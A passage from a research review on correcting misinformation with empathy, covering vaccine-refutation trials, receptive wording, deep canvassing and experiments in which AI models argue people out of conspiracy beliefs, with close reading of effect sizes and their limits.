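The first experiment tested only the eliciting step, on 226 British participants who had not received a COVID-19 vaccine. Half explained, step by step, how they had arrived at their position on three arguments against vaccination, and half just listed their reasons. Earlier research had suggested that people who try to explain a position discover how little they know and become less extreme. Support for the arguments fell slightly in both groups, but only the explainers felt less able to justify their position. Neither group's attitudes to vaccination changed. In the later experiments, people who had done an unrelated task lost about as much confidence as the explainers did,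 and in the fourth, support fell further among those who had read about dental hygiene instead. Asking for explanations did not entrench anyone's views, but it led some people to quit. In the fourth experiment, 47 participants dropped out of the groups that had to write explanations, compared with 6 from the other groups.

In the second experiment, 1,100 British participants read an online exchange in which Tom argued against vaccines and a doctor replied. In one group's version, the doctor said only that the recommended vaccines were safe and effective. In the other, the doctor affirmed Tom's concern and then refuted his argument in detail. Participants found the second reply far more compelling (5.18 against 3.72 on a seven-point scale). This is a large effect, but only the second reply gave reasons, so the affirmation may explain little of it. Afterward, support for Tom's argument was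 almost the same in both groups (3.45 and 3.42).

That last result is partly reassuring, because affirming Tom did not make his argument more popular overall. But among participants who trusted doctors most, support for the argument fell less after the affirming reply than after the one-line reply. Perhaps a doctor who grants that Tom has a point makes him look more reasonable to people who would otherwise have dismissed the argument. Holford did not plan this analysis in advance, so the pattern may not be real, but designers of sympathetic assistants should look for this kind of harm.

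The third experiment, with 519 unvaccinated British participants, combined the steps into a full interview. The comparison group did an unrelated writing task and received the one-line reply. Both groups then read the same page of vaccine facts. The affirming doctor again scored higher on every rating, including trust. A combined score for vaccine acceptance rose by 0.24 points after the full interview and by 0.16 points in the comparison group. This difference was barely significant, and Holford added the analysis after none of the four separate measures had shown a significant difference.

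Only the fourth experiment tested affirmation separately from refutation. Its 700 participants were Americans who did not have a positive view of the COVID-19 vaccines. One group got the full interview, one saw only the one-line reply, one got the one-line reply and the page of facts, and one got a direct refutation and the facts. The direct refutation gave the same reasons as the affirming one, but the doctor opened with "That's not true" and used colder, more impersonal language. The table shows the average ratings. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least as large between the two refutations if affirmation had no effect, after adjusting for participants' earlier views and trust in doctors.

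| Rating | One-line reply | Direct refutation | Affirming refutation | Probability if affirmation had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support for the reply (1–7) | 3.05 | 3.19 | 3.83 | 0.013 |
| How compelling it was (1–7) | 2.72 | 3.68 | 4.13 | 0.144 |
| Openness to hearing more (1–7) | 3.79 | 3.81 | 4.16 | 0.627 |
| Trust in the doctor (1–5) | 2.56 | 2.84 | 3.03 | 0.570 |

The affirming refutation has the highest average in every row, but only the difference in support is statistically significant, and a strict correction for testing four ratings would raise its p-value just above the usual 0.05 cutoff. With about 165 people in each group, an experiment this size would miss a small true effect roughly half the time, so affirmation may have slightly improved the other ratings too. Most of the advantage in how compelling people found the reply came from giving reasons at all.

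The affirmation made no detectable difference to what people believed. Vaccine acceptance rose by 0.13 points after the full interview, 0.09 after the direct refutation and 0.15 after the one-line reply and page of facts. These increases did not differ significantly. The two refutations also did not differ in how far they reduced support for the arguments against vaccination. Plain information did about as well as the more elaborate replies, as it had in the Iraq experiment with the graph.

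The comparison also somewhat favored affirmation, because the direct reply was cold as well as unsympathetic, and a neutral correction might have done better. The published article, as quoted in VaccineNation's *Empathetic correction of misinformation for vaccine uptake*, reports that affirming people "seems not to enhance belief revision" but improves how they perceive the refutation. Fasce and colleagues later describe the experiments more favorably, writing that empathetic messages beat a non-empathetic refutation on trust and openness as well as support, but the table does not show this.

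These results don't prove that affirmation is useless, because participants were reading about a stranger's conversation, and the doctor's sympathy was for Tom. In *Debunking health misinformation with empathy*, Schmid (2026) suggests that empathy might reduce belief in misinformation by making a correction feel less threatening to a person's attitude roots. Schmid helped run the experiments but still presents this as a proposal. It resembles the reasoning behind self-affirmation, and a threat to one's own beliefs is hard to reproduce by showing people a threat to someone else's.

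### Ten doctors in each group

For the Romanian field test, Fasce and colleagues recruited 30 family doctors in one county. Ten took a six-hour course in the Empathetic Refutational Interview, ten took a six-hour course in motivational interviewing, and ten had no training. The doctors then talked with 334 hesitant patients about vaccines against influenza or human papillomavirus (HPV), a virus that can cause cancer.

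Patients' willingness to get vaccinated rose most after the refutational interview, by 1.79 points, compared with 1.26 after motivational interviewing and 0.43 after talking to untrained doctors. But the doctors had chosen their own group, officially based on which day they were free, and their patients differed from the start. Patients in the refutational group began with much more negative attitudes than the untrained doctors' patients (3.97 against 5.42), so they had more room to improve. People with extreme scores also tend to score closer to the average when they answer a second time.

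Fasce and colleagues therefore ran a further analysis that accounted for where patients had started and which doctor they saw. The differences in attitudes were no longer significant. Willingness remained significantly higher in the refutational group than in the untrained group, while the difference between the motivational interviewing and untrained groups was just short of significance. Patients whose doctors had learned motivational interviewing were significantly more likely to book an appointment than patients of untrained doctors, but the refutational group's difference from the untrained group was just short of significance.

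The two trained groups had similar results on both outcomes but fell on opposite sides of the significance threshold, which isn't enough to conclude that refutation changes attitudes and motivational interviewing changes behavior. With ten doctors in each group, a couple of persuasive individuals could account for much of the difference. It is safer to conclude that the refutation did no visible harm, since patients who heard their doctor refute a misconception were about as satisfied as those who didn't and weren't noticeably less willing to book.

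The field test cannot isolate the effect of acknowledgement either. Trained doctors also received short guides to the facts and common misconceptions about each vaccine, and those in the refutational group could look up replies on a website, any of which could have helped. Even the untrained doctors spent more time than usual listening to patients, and half of their supposedly hesitant patients booked an appointment. Fasce and colleagues want a future trial to include doctors who give only a factual refutation, which is the comparison most needed to test whether validation helps when disagreeing. They also recorded appointments rather than vaccinations, and some patients who booked may not have turned up.

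Several doctors compared both methods to sales techniques for steering patients. The trial was not designed to determine whether such steering is manipulative, which is a separate question from whether it works.

### Learning the warm half

Teaching this style of correction, to people or to models, means teaching both affirmation and refutation. Holford and Mäki (2025) tested how well health professionals learn both from written examples. They randomly assigned 347 nurses, doctors, medical students and other health workers in Britain and Finland to read six short consultations. In the versions read by 167 participants, the fictional professional identified the attitude root, affirmed the patient, corrected the misconception and gave the facts. The other 180 read versions with the same facts but no affirmation or refutation. Afterward, everyone wrote replies to two arguments against vaccination,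 and coders noted what each reply contained.

The professionals who had read the full examples were much more likely to affirm the patient, with an odds ratio of 4.57. If 20 percent of replies in the comparison group contained an affirmation, for example, that ratio would mean about 53 percent did in the group that read the full examples. The odds ratio for correcting the misconception was only 1.40, and the difference was not significant after Holford and Mäki adjusted for testing seven outcomes. They also found no significant difference in how often the professionals gave facts, but the estimate was in the wrong direction, with lower odds among those who had read the full examples.

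The professionals may have learned more than warmth. The 95 percent confidence interval for corrections runs from roughly no effect to a doubling of the odds, and the coders often disagreed about what a reply contained, which makes real differences harder to detect. But the large gap between the two odds ratios suggests that affirmation was easier to learn. Holford and Mäki think their examples may not have made the refutation clear or stressed it enough, and that the training was too short. The whole survey took a median of 25 minutes.

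Another plausible explanation is that affirmations are easier to reuse. A nurse who has read "I can see why you would worry about that" can say it to a patient with any worry. A refutation has to explain what is wrong with one particular claim, so it is little help with another. If so, people need material to consult as well as practice. The Romanian doctors' results are consistent with this. After six hours of training, and with the website to consult, those in the refutational group reported much less difficulty answering arguments against vaccines, including the claim that vaccines overwhelm the immune system. The doctors who learned motivational interviewing reported no significant change. However, these are self-ratings from ten doctors per group, and doctors may feel able to refute a claim without doing it well.

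Holford, Anderson and colleagues (2026) saw the opposite failure in *Piloting short empathetic refutational interview modules in clinical training*, where British health workers practiced the method in role plays. Trainees tended to go straight to correcting the patient and giving facts, even when instructed to ask about concerns and affirm them. In the controlled part of the study, 31 trainees took a one-hour module on the method and 30 took an ordinary communication module. Confidence rose about as much in both groups, and the researchers did not measure whether the trainees' conversations improved.

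The two findings are compatible. Health workers already have a habit of correcting people and fall back on it under the pressure of a live conversation, whereas a written exercise gives them time to add the sympathetic opening they have just read. The training did not reliably get them to both acknowledge and correct in either setting. Teaching them to do both probably takes more time than a busy clinic can spare. When Quebec decided to offer motivational interviews to all mothers of newborns, its health ministry trained dedicated vaccination advisers instead of doctors.

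A language model's training data usually includes the standard rebuttals to a common myth, so the model does not need a website to look them up. But it could still learn to open sympathetically more readily than it learns to follow with a correction, since the opening is much the same in every example. Holford and Mäki scored affirmation and correction as separate outcomes, and would have missed the problem if they had counted only affirmations. Anyone training a model would also need to count the replies that contain both.

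## Experiments on tone and listening between people

People can learn to sound more open to an opposing view from a page of instructions, whereas the doctors in the Romanian trial needed six hours to learn their method. Researchers have tested such wording, and the related skill of listening, on thousands of people discussing politics, vaccines and false news stories. It usually improves what people think of the speaker, and it can make them more willing to keep talking. But in experiments that changed the tone but not the message, it did not detectably change more minds.

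### The wording of receptiveness

In *Conversational receptiveness* (2020), Yeomans, Minson and colleagues studied which words make people feel that an opponent is taking their view seriously. Participants replied to someone they disagreed with about a controversial issue, such as how universities should handle accusations of sexual assault. Other people who disagreed with the writers rated how receptive each reply sounded, and the researchers used 543 of the replies to build an algorithm that predicts the ratings from the wording.

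A follow-up, *Conversational receptiveness transmits between parties and bridges ideological conflict*, rebuilt the algorithm with texts from 2,860 writers. The table shows how much each kind of wording raises or lowers a text's score.

| Wording | Examples | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | "I agree," "you are right" | +0.26 |
| Acknowledgement | "I understand," "I see your point" | +0.26 |
| Subjectivity | "I think," "in my opinion" | +0.05 |
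| Hedges | "sometimes," "perhaps" | +0.04 |
| Positive emotion | "great" | +0.03 |
| Reasoning | "because," "therefore" | −0.004 |
| Negative emotion | "terrible" | −0.006 |
| Explicit disagreement | "I don't agree" | −0.02 |
| Limiting adverbs | "just," "only" | −0.05 |
| Negation | "did not," "never" | −0.07 |

The score gives agreement and acknowledgement almost the same weight, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use it to train an assistant. "I see your point" acknowledges the parent who blames the vaccine, while "you are right" endorses a false claim. *Promoting Constructive Deliberation* (Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan, 2024) separates the two for a different reason, which is that agreement and acknowledgement may establish different degrees of common ground and so could affect how receptive a reply sounds.

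The score is also a rough measure. Raters agreed on which of two replies was more receptive 60.6 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. The algorithm did about as well, at 60.7 percent. A model built from research on politeness reached only 54.8 percent, so sounding receptive involves more than being polite. People don't seem to know this, because those who are told to sound more receptive fall back on politeness and formality, according to slides from the Harvard Kennedy School.

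Julia Minson, one of the researchers, condensed the findings into a recipe called H.E.A.R. Minson (2026), in *Ways to keep talking — and maybe find way forward — amid riven times*, explains its four parts:

- **Hedge your claims**, with words such as "perhaps" and "most."
- **Emphasize agreement** by naming a value or goal that both people share.
- **Acknowledge the other perspective** by restating it in your own words. "I hear you, but" does not count, because it offers no evidence of having listened.
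- **Reframe to the positive** by replacing words such as "can't" and "hate" with positive ones.

Minson also advises against "because" and "therefore," which can sound condescending. But the algorithm gives them almost no weight, and a correction usually needs an explanation, so an assistant has little reason to avoid either word.

A reply to the parent that follows the whole recipe might begin like this:

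> "I understand that you're worried about this fever and suspect the shot was too much for her immune system. We both want her to be safe and comfortable. I think her immune system is probably coping well. A fever after a shot is often a sign that the immune system is responding, and the fever usually passes in a day or two."

This is kind and contains nothing false. But it no longer includes the sentence "the vaccine has not overloaded her immune system," because the recipe discourages "not" and encourages "probably." A tired parent could conclude that the vaccine did overload their daughter's immune system and that she is coping.

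### What receptive wording changes

Research on receptiveness measures several outcomes that are easy to confuse. People may think better of a speaker, become more willing to talk to the speaker again, or change their minds, and any of these can happen without the others.

The evidence is strongest for how people judge the speaker. Yeomans and colleagues paired 238 senior managers from state and local government, and similar organizations, with someone who disagreed with them about the death penalty, public sector unions or police brutality. After five rounds of online chat, the managers preferred receptive partners as teammates, advisers and representatives of their workplace. Managers' ratings of their own receptiveness did not predict how receptive their partners found them. In a separate analysis, Wikipedia editors who wrote more receptive posts received fewer personal attacks from editors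 who disagreed with them. Both results are correlations, and agreeable people may both write receptively and get on well with others.

The follow-up research tested cause and effect by having 729 liberals and conservatives reply to a political opponent. About half first learned four features of receptive wording, and the others read about a newly discovered species of fish. More than 2,300 people on the opposing side then read the replies and judged whether the writer seemed trustworthy, reasonable, likeable and worth talking to again. Trained writers averaged 3.07 out of 5, compared with 2.52 for the others. Readers' opinions of other people on the writer's side rose much less, from 2.17 to 2.25.

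Readers' replies became somewhat more receptive, by about a seventh as much as the training had changed the writers' language. The researchers had considered that a hedging, accommodating writer might instead invite opponents to argue more forcefully. If people respond to machines in the same way, a receptive assistant might get calmer messages back.

In an exploratory analysis, agreement explained about 27 percent of the improvement in ratings, acknowledgement 12 percent, avoiding negation 9 percent and hedges only 1 percent. Agreement may help in politics because opponents tend to overestimate how far apart they are, so finding common ground corrects a misunderstanding. An assistant correcting a false claim has less to agree with. It can honestly share the parent's wish to keep the child safe, but it cannot agree with the parent's claim about the vaccine.

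The evidence on persuasion is weaker than some descriptions suggest. Yeomans and colleagues report that readers saw messages written with the recipe as more persuasive. In a summary for Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the researchers make the stronger claim that training made people more persuasive. Readers can find an argument persuasive and still reject it, and Holford found a similar gap between ratings and beliefs in experiments on vaccine refutations. The follow-up research did not directly examine whether anyone's attitudes changed.

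Minson, Hagmann and Luo (2023), in *Beyond persuasion*, studied a disagreement much closer to the parent's. In five experiments, they trained supporters of COVID-19 vaccines to write or talk receptively to people who were hesitant. In some experiments, the comparison group was told to be as persuasive as possible. The hesitant participants found the trained supporters more reasonable and trustworthy, but the trained and comparison groups were equally persuasive. This suggests that a speaker can be receptive without becoming much less persuasive, but it doesn't show that receptiveness makes a speaker more persuasive.

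In another of the experiments, participants became 50 percent more willing to discuss vaccines with an opponent after learning about receptiveness and hearing that the opponent had learned about it too. Some of that increase may come from expecting a pleasant conversation, which a user might not expect from an unfamiliar assistant.

### Corrections that differ only in tone

Experiments on social media corrections test the effect of tone on belief more directly. In *Do the right thing* (2020), Bode, Vraga and Tully showed 610 Americans a simulated Twitter feed. It included a post claiming that pasteurization destroys the nutrients in milk. Some participants saw no correction. The others saw two replies that gave the same facts in one of three tones:

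- **Neutral:** "This isn't true."
- **Affirming:** "I know it can be super confusing, but this isn't true."
- **Uncivil:** "Oh come on, don't be stupid."

All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. The uncivil version made even the original post seem ruder, but it did not make the facts less convincing. Unlike Holford's experiments, this one compared an affirming correction with a neutral one as well as a hostile one, so it is a better test of what affirmation adds to plain speaking.

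The experiment's main limitation is that the participants were bystanders. Nobody had called them stupid or told them that their confusion was understandable, so the results provide little evidence about whether sympathy helps the person who made the mistake. The affirmation was also slight, and participants did not rate it as more civil than the neutral version. With roughly 150 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a small difference between the tones.

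*You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (Martel, Mosleh and Rand, 2021) tested corrections on the people who had made the mistake. The researchers showed 2,228 Americans real and false headlines and asked which ones they would share. The 1,589 who chose to share a false one then imagined receiving a public comment on their post. The direct version began, "No way do I believe this article—it's definitely not true." The hedged version began, "I'm not sure about this article—it might not be true." Both then cited Snopes, a fact-checking site, as evidence against the headline.

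Participants found the hedged comment politer and less aggressive, and they thought slightly better of the person who wrote it. But they were no more likely to reply to it, and their view of the article's accuracy changed by about the same amount with either version. Independent raters judged written replies to the hedged comment to be very slightly more accepting of the correction, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Participants who did better on a test of analytic thinking were more accepting of either version, and this mattered more than the comment's tone.

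Neither experiment involved a real dispute, and real disputes can go worse. American Libraries' *Study correcting lies on Twitter makes misinfo worse* describes a field study in which MIT researchers politely corrected 2,000 Twitter users who had shared false news articles, and concluded that correcting people publicly was a bad idea. Politeness evidently did not prevent the harm, although being corrected in front of followers is more embarrassing than in a private chat.

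### When a hedge hides the correction

In the experiment by Martel and colleagues, hedged comments changed beliefs about as much as direct ones. This does not establish that hedging is harmless, because every hedged comment went on to report what Snopes had found. Someone who read "I'm not sure about this article" learned in the next sentence that a fact-checker had called the headline false or traced it to a site that deliberately makes up stories. In a chat, the hedged sentence may be all the correction the user gets. The researchers also did not ask participants what they thought the commenter believed, which would have shown whether the hedge had obscured the message.

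Kambhatla and colleagues note that hedges may weaken a claim while strengthening the argument, because a hedged claim is harder to disprove. That helps a debater but makes an assistant less useful. For example, "Her immune system is probably coping well" is hard to disprove partly because it gives the parent so little information.

Minson anticipates the worry about hedging true claims. She answers that hedging is meant to show engagement with the other person's view, and that on complex issues it makes the speaker seem more thoughtful. This is reasonable advice for an argument about gun laws, where thoughtful people disagree, but it works less well for facts. One of her examples begins with the claim that most doctors believe COVID-19 vaccines are generally safe and effective, and ends with people who "have experienced dangerous side effects," which may well be the part a hesitant reader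 remembers.

An assistant can avoid the problem by hedging only what is uncertain. Nobody can promise the parent that the fever will be gone by Thursday, so "usually passes in a day or two" is an honest hedge. "Probably" in front of the correction would be dishonest, because the assistant has no real doubt about it. If hedges contribute as little to goodwill as the follow-up research suggests, removing this one costs almost nothing. A better version keeps the acknowledgement and the shared goal but restores the plain denial:

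> "I understand that this fever has you worried, and that you suspect the shot was too much for her immune system. We both want her to be safe and comfortable. The vaccine has not overloaded her immune system. A fever after a shot is often a sign that it is responding, and it usually passes in a day or two."

### Listening on the doorstep

The best-known evidence that a sympathetic conversation can change minds comes from deep canvassing. A canvasser knocks on a voter's door, asks for their opinion on a subject such as transgender rights, and listens without judging, and then the two exchange personal stories. An earlier study of canvassing, by LaCour and Green, turned out to rest on falsified data. According to Inverse's *Talking to Bigots Temporarily Cures Bigotry*, the episode made the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla wonder whether they could devise a real test.

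In a 2016 experiment with 501 voters in South Florida, a single conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The same researchers then ran three larger experiments, reported in *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), in which 230 canvassers talked to 6,869 voters in seven places about transgender people or unauthorized immigrants. In the first, conversations that used only arguments had no effect on attitudes to immigrants, but otherwise identical conversations that added a nonjudgmental exchange of stories reduced hostile attitudes for at least four months. The effect was small (*d* = 0.08), which means that the average voter who had this second kind of conversation ended up more favorable than about 53 percent of the comparison group.

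The ten-minute conversations had a lasting effect, but the canvassers both listened and told stories, so these experiments cannot show which mattered. Kalla and Broockman (2023), in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice*, tested several kinds of storytelling separately and found support for what they call perspective-getting, in which people hear about the experiences of someone from the group. This suggests that what voters heard mattered more than how well the canvassers listened.

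Santoro, Broockman and colleagues isolated the effect of listening in *Listen for a change*. They suggest that listening might aid persuasion by encouraging people to think harder about a message, making them less defensive, and improving their opinion of the persuader. Trained canvassers held ten-minute video conversations about unauthorized immigration with 1,485 Americans. The researchers decided at random whether the canvasser would tell a persuasive story and, separately, whether they would practice high-quality listening. The Varsity's *Can listening make you more persuasive* (2025) reports that high-quality listening increased trust and reduced defensiveness but did not make the conversations more persuasive.

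This result fits poorly with the idea, from self-affirmation theory, that people accept more evidence once they feel less threatened. People became less defensive and trusted the canvasser more, but their views moved no further. Something other than defensiveness may have been holding them back. Another possibility is that listening helps more with factual errors than with attitudes to immigration, which depend heavily on values.

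Evidence from text conversations is consistent with this result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) found that persuaders who relied mainly on stories, values or reflective listening were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts, although they chose their own approach rather than being assigned one.

### An AI that rewords an argument about guns

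Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse*, used an AI system to add acknowledgement to conversations between people. In October 2022, they recruited 1,574 Americans and paired supporters of stricter gun laws with people who did not want them. In some pairs, GPT-3, an early large language model, offered one person three rewordings of certain messages before they were sent. One restated the partner's point, one validated the partner's right to a different opinion, and one was simply more polite. The writer could choose one, edit it or send the original.

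Writers accepted about two-thirds of the 2,742 suggestions. The accepted versions contained more acknowledgement, agreement and hedging than the originals, but the topics stayed the same. The experiment therefore comes close to changing the delivery but not the substance of live conversations in which people were defending their own opinions.

Suggestions to one person also improved the conversation for their partner, who received none. If at least one message had prompted suggestions, partners rated the quality of the conversation, including whether they felt heard, understood and respected, about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did. They also scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity, meaning willingness to respect political opponents and hear them out. The difference in reciprocity was about 6 points in conversations long enough for all four planned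 rounds of suggestions. Fewer than half of the participants had a conversation that long, and people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave.

The writers who received the suggestions also became more willing to respect their opponents, but they did not rate their conversations clearly higher. That makes sense, because their partners had no help acknowledging them.

Attitudes to gun laws shifted slightly in all the conversations, but the suggestions did not increase the shift for either person. Argyle and colleagues had predicted this and found it reassuring, because they wanted to improve political debate without pushing anyone toward a position. The result is disappointing if an assistant's aim is to correct a mistake, but it also suggests that acknowledgement does not covertly manipulate people, at least when it is used sparingly and both people hold firm opinions.

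Minson argues that being someone others want to keep talking to is the key to influence. This is plausible for relatives or colleagues, who have many chances to return to a subject. A hesitant parent who felt respected might come back with another question before the next appointment and change their mind then. So far, though, the benefits of a single conversation seem to fade before they could accumulate. Argyle and colleagues contacted their participants again nearly three months later and found no remaining effect on any outcome. An experiment that followed the same people through repeated conversations could show whether goodwill eventually makes them more open to correction.

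## Experiments in which an AI argues with people's beliefs

An AI system can argue with thousands of people, and researchers can vary its delivery more easily than a doctor's or canvasser's by rewriting its instructions to make it warmer, briefer or more factual. In experiments, conversations with an AI have substantially lowered people's confidence in false beliefs, including conspiracy theories they had held firmly. Most of this effect seems to come from the evidence the AI presents. An AI that showed much less warmth was about as effective, while a warm AI that gave almost no evidence was much less effective. But none of the AIs was rude, and the participants were paid volunteers, so it is still unclear whether warmth keeps a reluctant person in the conversation.

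### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed the description into one statement, and the participant rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who rated it at least 50.

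The participant then had three rounds of conversation with the model, which took about eight minutes. The model had the participant's reasons and rating, and instructions to persuade them that the theory was unsupported. A control group talked to the model about a neutral topic. Afterward, everyone rated the statement again.

In the first of two experiments, belief fell 16.8 points further after the argument than in the control group (*d* = 1.15). In the second, the difference was 12.3 points (*d* = 0.79). Belief dropped by about a fifth of its starting level in both. The researchers contacted participants from the first experiment again after ten days and two months, and detected no fading of the effect. People who considered the theory extremely important to their worldview moved less, by about 6 points.

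These effects are far larger than those of the vaccine interviews or deep canvassing. The *d* values exaggerate the difference somewhat, because excluding people with low ratings narrowed the spread of starting ratings, which makes any shift look bigger. But a drop of 12 to 17 points is still large.

The model was also polite. Nieman Lab's *An AI chatbot helped Americans who believe in conspiracy theories* (2024) reprints a conversation with someone who thought that aliens had appeared at a Miami mall. The model first said that it appreciated the person's perspective and that it was understandable to question such a large police response. It then explained why so many officers might have come. The person's belief fell from 78 to 12. The model's approach is close to validating disagreement, but this is one striking case out of thousands, and it doesn't show whether the sympathy or the explanation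 changed the person's mind.

### Removing one ingredient at a time

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) changed one feature of the conversation at a time to test how each affected belief. Their first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, and their second had 903 and used the newer GPT-5.2. The table shows the average drop in belief in each condition.

| Experiment | Condition | What was different | Fall in belief (points) |
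|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Nothing: the AI tried to persuade, as in 2024 | 10.9 |
| 1 | Just-the-Facts | The AI's instructions were to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| 1 | Concise | The AI's replies were about half as long | 13.8 |
| 1 | Overt | Participants knew that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| 1 | Adversarial | Participants expected a debate | 11.9 |
| 1 | Abstracted Summary | The statement they rated left out their specific evidence | 13.3 |
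| 1 | Belief-First Rating | They rated their belief before describing their evidence in detail | 10.3 |
| 1 | No Facts | The AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| 2 | Baseline | Nothing | 14.6 |
| 2 | Single Message | The AI wrote one tailored message, with no conversation | 11.8 |
| 2 | Control | The conversation was about an unrelated topic | 1.4 |

In the first experiment, only the No Facts condition differed clearly from the baseline. The open warning in the Overt condition made no detectable difference. That is reassuring, because an honest assistant cannot hide its purpose as the self-affirmation researchers did.

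The Just-the-Facts condition is the most relevant to disagreeing while validating the user. David Rand, one of the researchers, told Nieman Lab in 2024 that they had instructed the AI not to build rapport and that it worked just as well. The published instructions for this condition ask for accurate information about the evidence and a detailed response to the participant's claims, but they don't forbid building rapport. Even so, the model dropped much of its warmth when following them.

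An LLM judge rated the AI's first message in each conversation on 16 persuasion strategies, which the researchers combined into five groups. One group, rapport, covers validating the participant, finding shared values and attending to the feelings behind the belief. Just-the-Facts messages scored 1.42 standard deviations lower than baseline messages on rapport, but about the same on evidence. Concise messages also contained much less rapport and only slightly less evidence. Neither change made the conversation detectably less effective.

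The No Facts condition is close to the opposite case. Its messages had as much rapport as the baseline, but the conversations averaged 0.7 specific factual claims instead of about 13. The AI still had to make clear that it thought the theory was false. It used stories, comparisons and appeals to feeling, likening one participant's theory about the moon landing to a thrilling book. An earlier preprint of *Just the facts* described this condition's effect as null, but the later figures show a small drop of 3.8 points.

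Even that drop may overstate what warmth can do without evidence. Belief also fell by 1.4 points in the second experiment's control group, whose members had discussed subjects such as cats and dogs. The AI also did not always follow its instructions. It made an argument to one participant by asking them to think about how hard it would be for a global group to keep a secret for centuries.

Warmth without evidence may also have hidden the disagreement. In the No Facts condition, about 13 percent of participants' written comments suggested that the AI had reaffirmed what they already believed, compared with 7.5 percent in the other conditions. The difference is barely significant, and the model that sorted the comments made some mistakes. But the parent of the feverish girl would face the same danger of missing the disagreement if a reply offered sympathy without explanation.

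Warmth may still add something. The 95 percent interval for Just-the-Facts compared with the baseline runs from 3.7 points less effective to 4.9 points more effective, so warmth could account for as much as a third of the baseline effect without the experiment detecting it. A contribution that large would be useful, since it is roughly the size of the whole effect of the No Facts conversations.

A further analysis makes a contribution of that size less likely. Within each condition, each standard deviation of additional evidence in the first message went with a drop in belief about 4.9 points larger. The corresponding figure for rapport was −0.1. These are correlations, however, and the AI may have been warmest with the people who were hardest to persuade.

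The second experiment bears on whether rapport has to build up over a conversation. A single message kept an estimated 79 percent of the full conversation's effect, although the interval runs from 58 to 101 percent. A single message can still open with sympathy, so the experiment does not test acknowledgement. But the result is encouraging for the parent, who may well read only one reply.

### Who seems to be talking

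Perhaps people accept these corrections because a machine seems neutral, or because conceding a point to it is less embarrassing. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, tested this with 955 people. All of them talked to GPT-4o, but the researchers told some that it was an AI and others that it was an expert. Separately, they instructed the model to use either a neutral or a human-sounding tone.

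Neither the label nor the tone made a significant difference. Of the people who expected an expert, 45 percent later wrote about their partner in terms that showed they thought it was human, and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI did not change the result. This experiment is weaker evidence about sympathy than Just-the-Facts is, because a curt reply can sound human without acknowledging the other person.

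Boissin and colleagues also included 449 people whose mistaken beliefs involved no conspiracy, such as pseudoscientific claims. Their belief fell by about 5 points, compared with 10 among conspiracy believers. The parent's theory about an overloaded immune system is this kind of belief, so the results for conspiracy theories may overstate how well everyday corrections would work.

Other research suggests that the source of an argument sometimes matters. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, conclude that chatbots succeed despite being perceived as AI. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people who saw the model as politically biased rated it as less persuasive. In both cases the problem is distrust of the speaker, which wise feedback was also meant to remove. A sentence of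 sympathy might reduce that distrust, but so might a plain statement of where the information comes from.

### Conspiracy theories a few days old

An AI arguing about the moon landing can draw on decades of rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when the AI has few facts to offer. The researchers ran experiments within days of the shooting that wounded Donald Trump in July 2024 and the one that killed the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The first included 472 people who suspected a conspiracy, and the second included 1,042.

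Some participants argued with a Google model about their theory, some talked to it about cats and dogs, and some read a list of 15 sourced facts about the shooting. Arguing with the model lowered belief by 7.0 points after the first shooting and 7.5 after the second, compared with talking about pets. Reading the list lowered it by only about one point.

The weak result for the list suggests that facts alone may not be enough. The conversations also responded to each person's reasons, asked questions and built rapport, and any of these could explain the difference. In Just-the-Facts, the conversations were tailored but less warm, and they worked as well as the baseline, which suggests that tailoring mattered more than rapport. A parent who believes the overload theory because the fever began on the day of the shot needs an answer to that reason, and a standard leaflet on vaccine safety may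 not contain one.

The model also adapted its approach to the available evidence. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, it made fewer factual arguments than in conversations about older theories. It spent more time on how much was still unknown, how to find reliable sources, and questions that encouraged people to reflect. These methods may have worked because the participants had little evidence either. The researchers did not assign the strategies at random, so they cannot tell which ones helped.

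In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, the model wrongly told people that he had not been murdered. Assistants are most likely to make such mistakes about very recent events, which are also the hardest for users to check.

It is unclear whether the arguments made people more skeptical of later conspiracy theories. Two months after the Trump experiment, people who had argued with the AI were less likely to expect a cover-up of a second attempt on Trump's life. But a planned follow-up to the Kirk experiment found no effect on beliefs about a later church shooting.

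### Facts, listening and accuracy in political arguments

Political opinions are a harder test for a theory based on facts, since they depend partly on values. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers assigned the models positions to argue for, balanced between left and right, so the models were trying to persuade people rather than correct them.

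The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight instructions. The simplest was "Be as persuasive as you can," which moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. An instruction to focus on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points. Moral reframing, in which the persuader appeals to the listener's own values, and deep canvassing both did worse than the simple instruction.

Deep canvassing is the closest of the eight strategies to acknowledgement, so its poor results count against the idea that a sympathetic approach persuades. But the instructions also affected how much information people received. Across the eight strategies, models were more persuasive when they made more factual claims, by about 0.3 points per extra claim. The deep canvassing conversations may have done poorly because they contained too little evidence, not because of the listening. A fair test would have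 added the listening and kept the number of claims the same.

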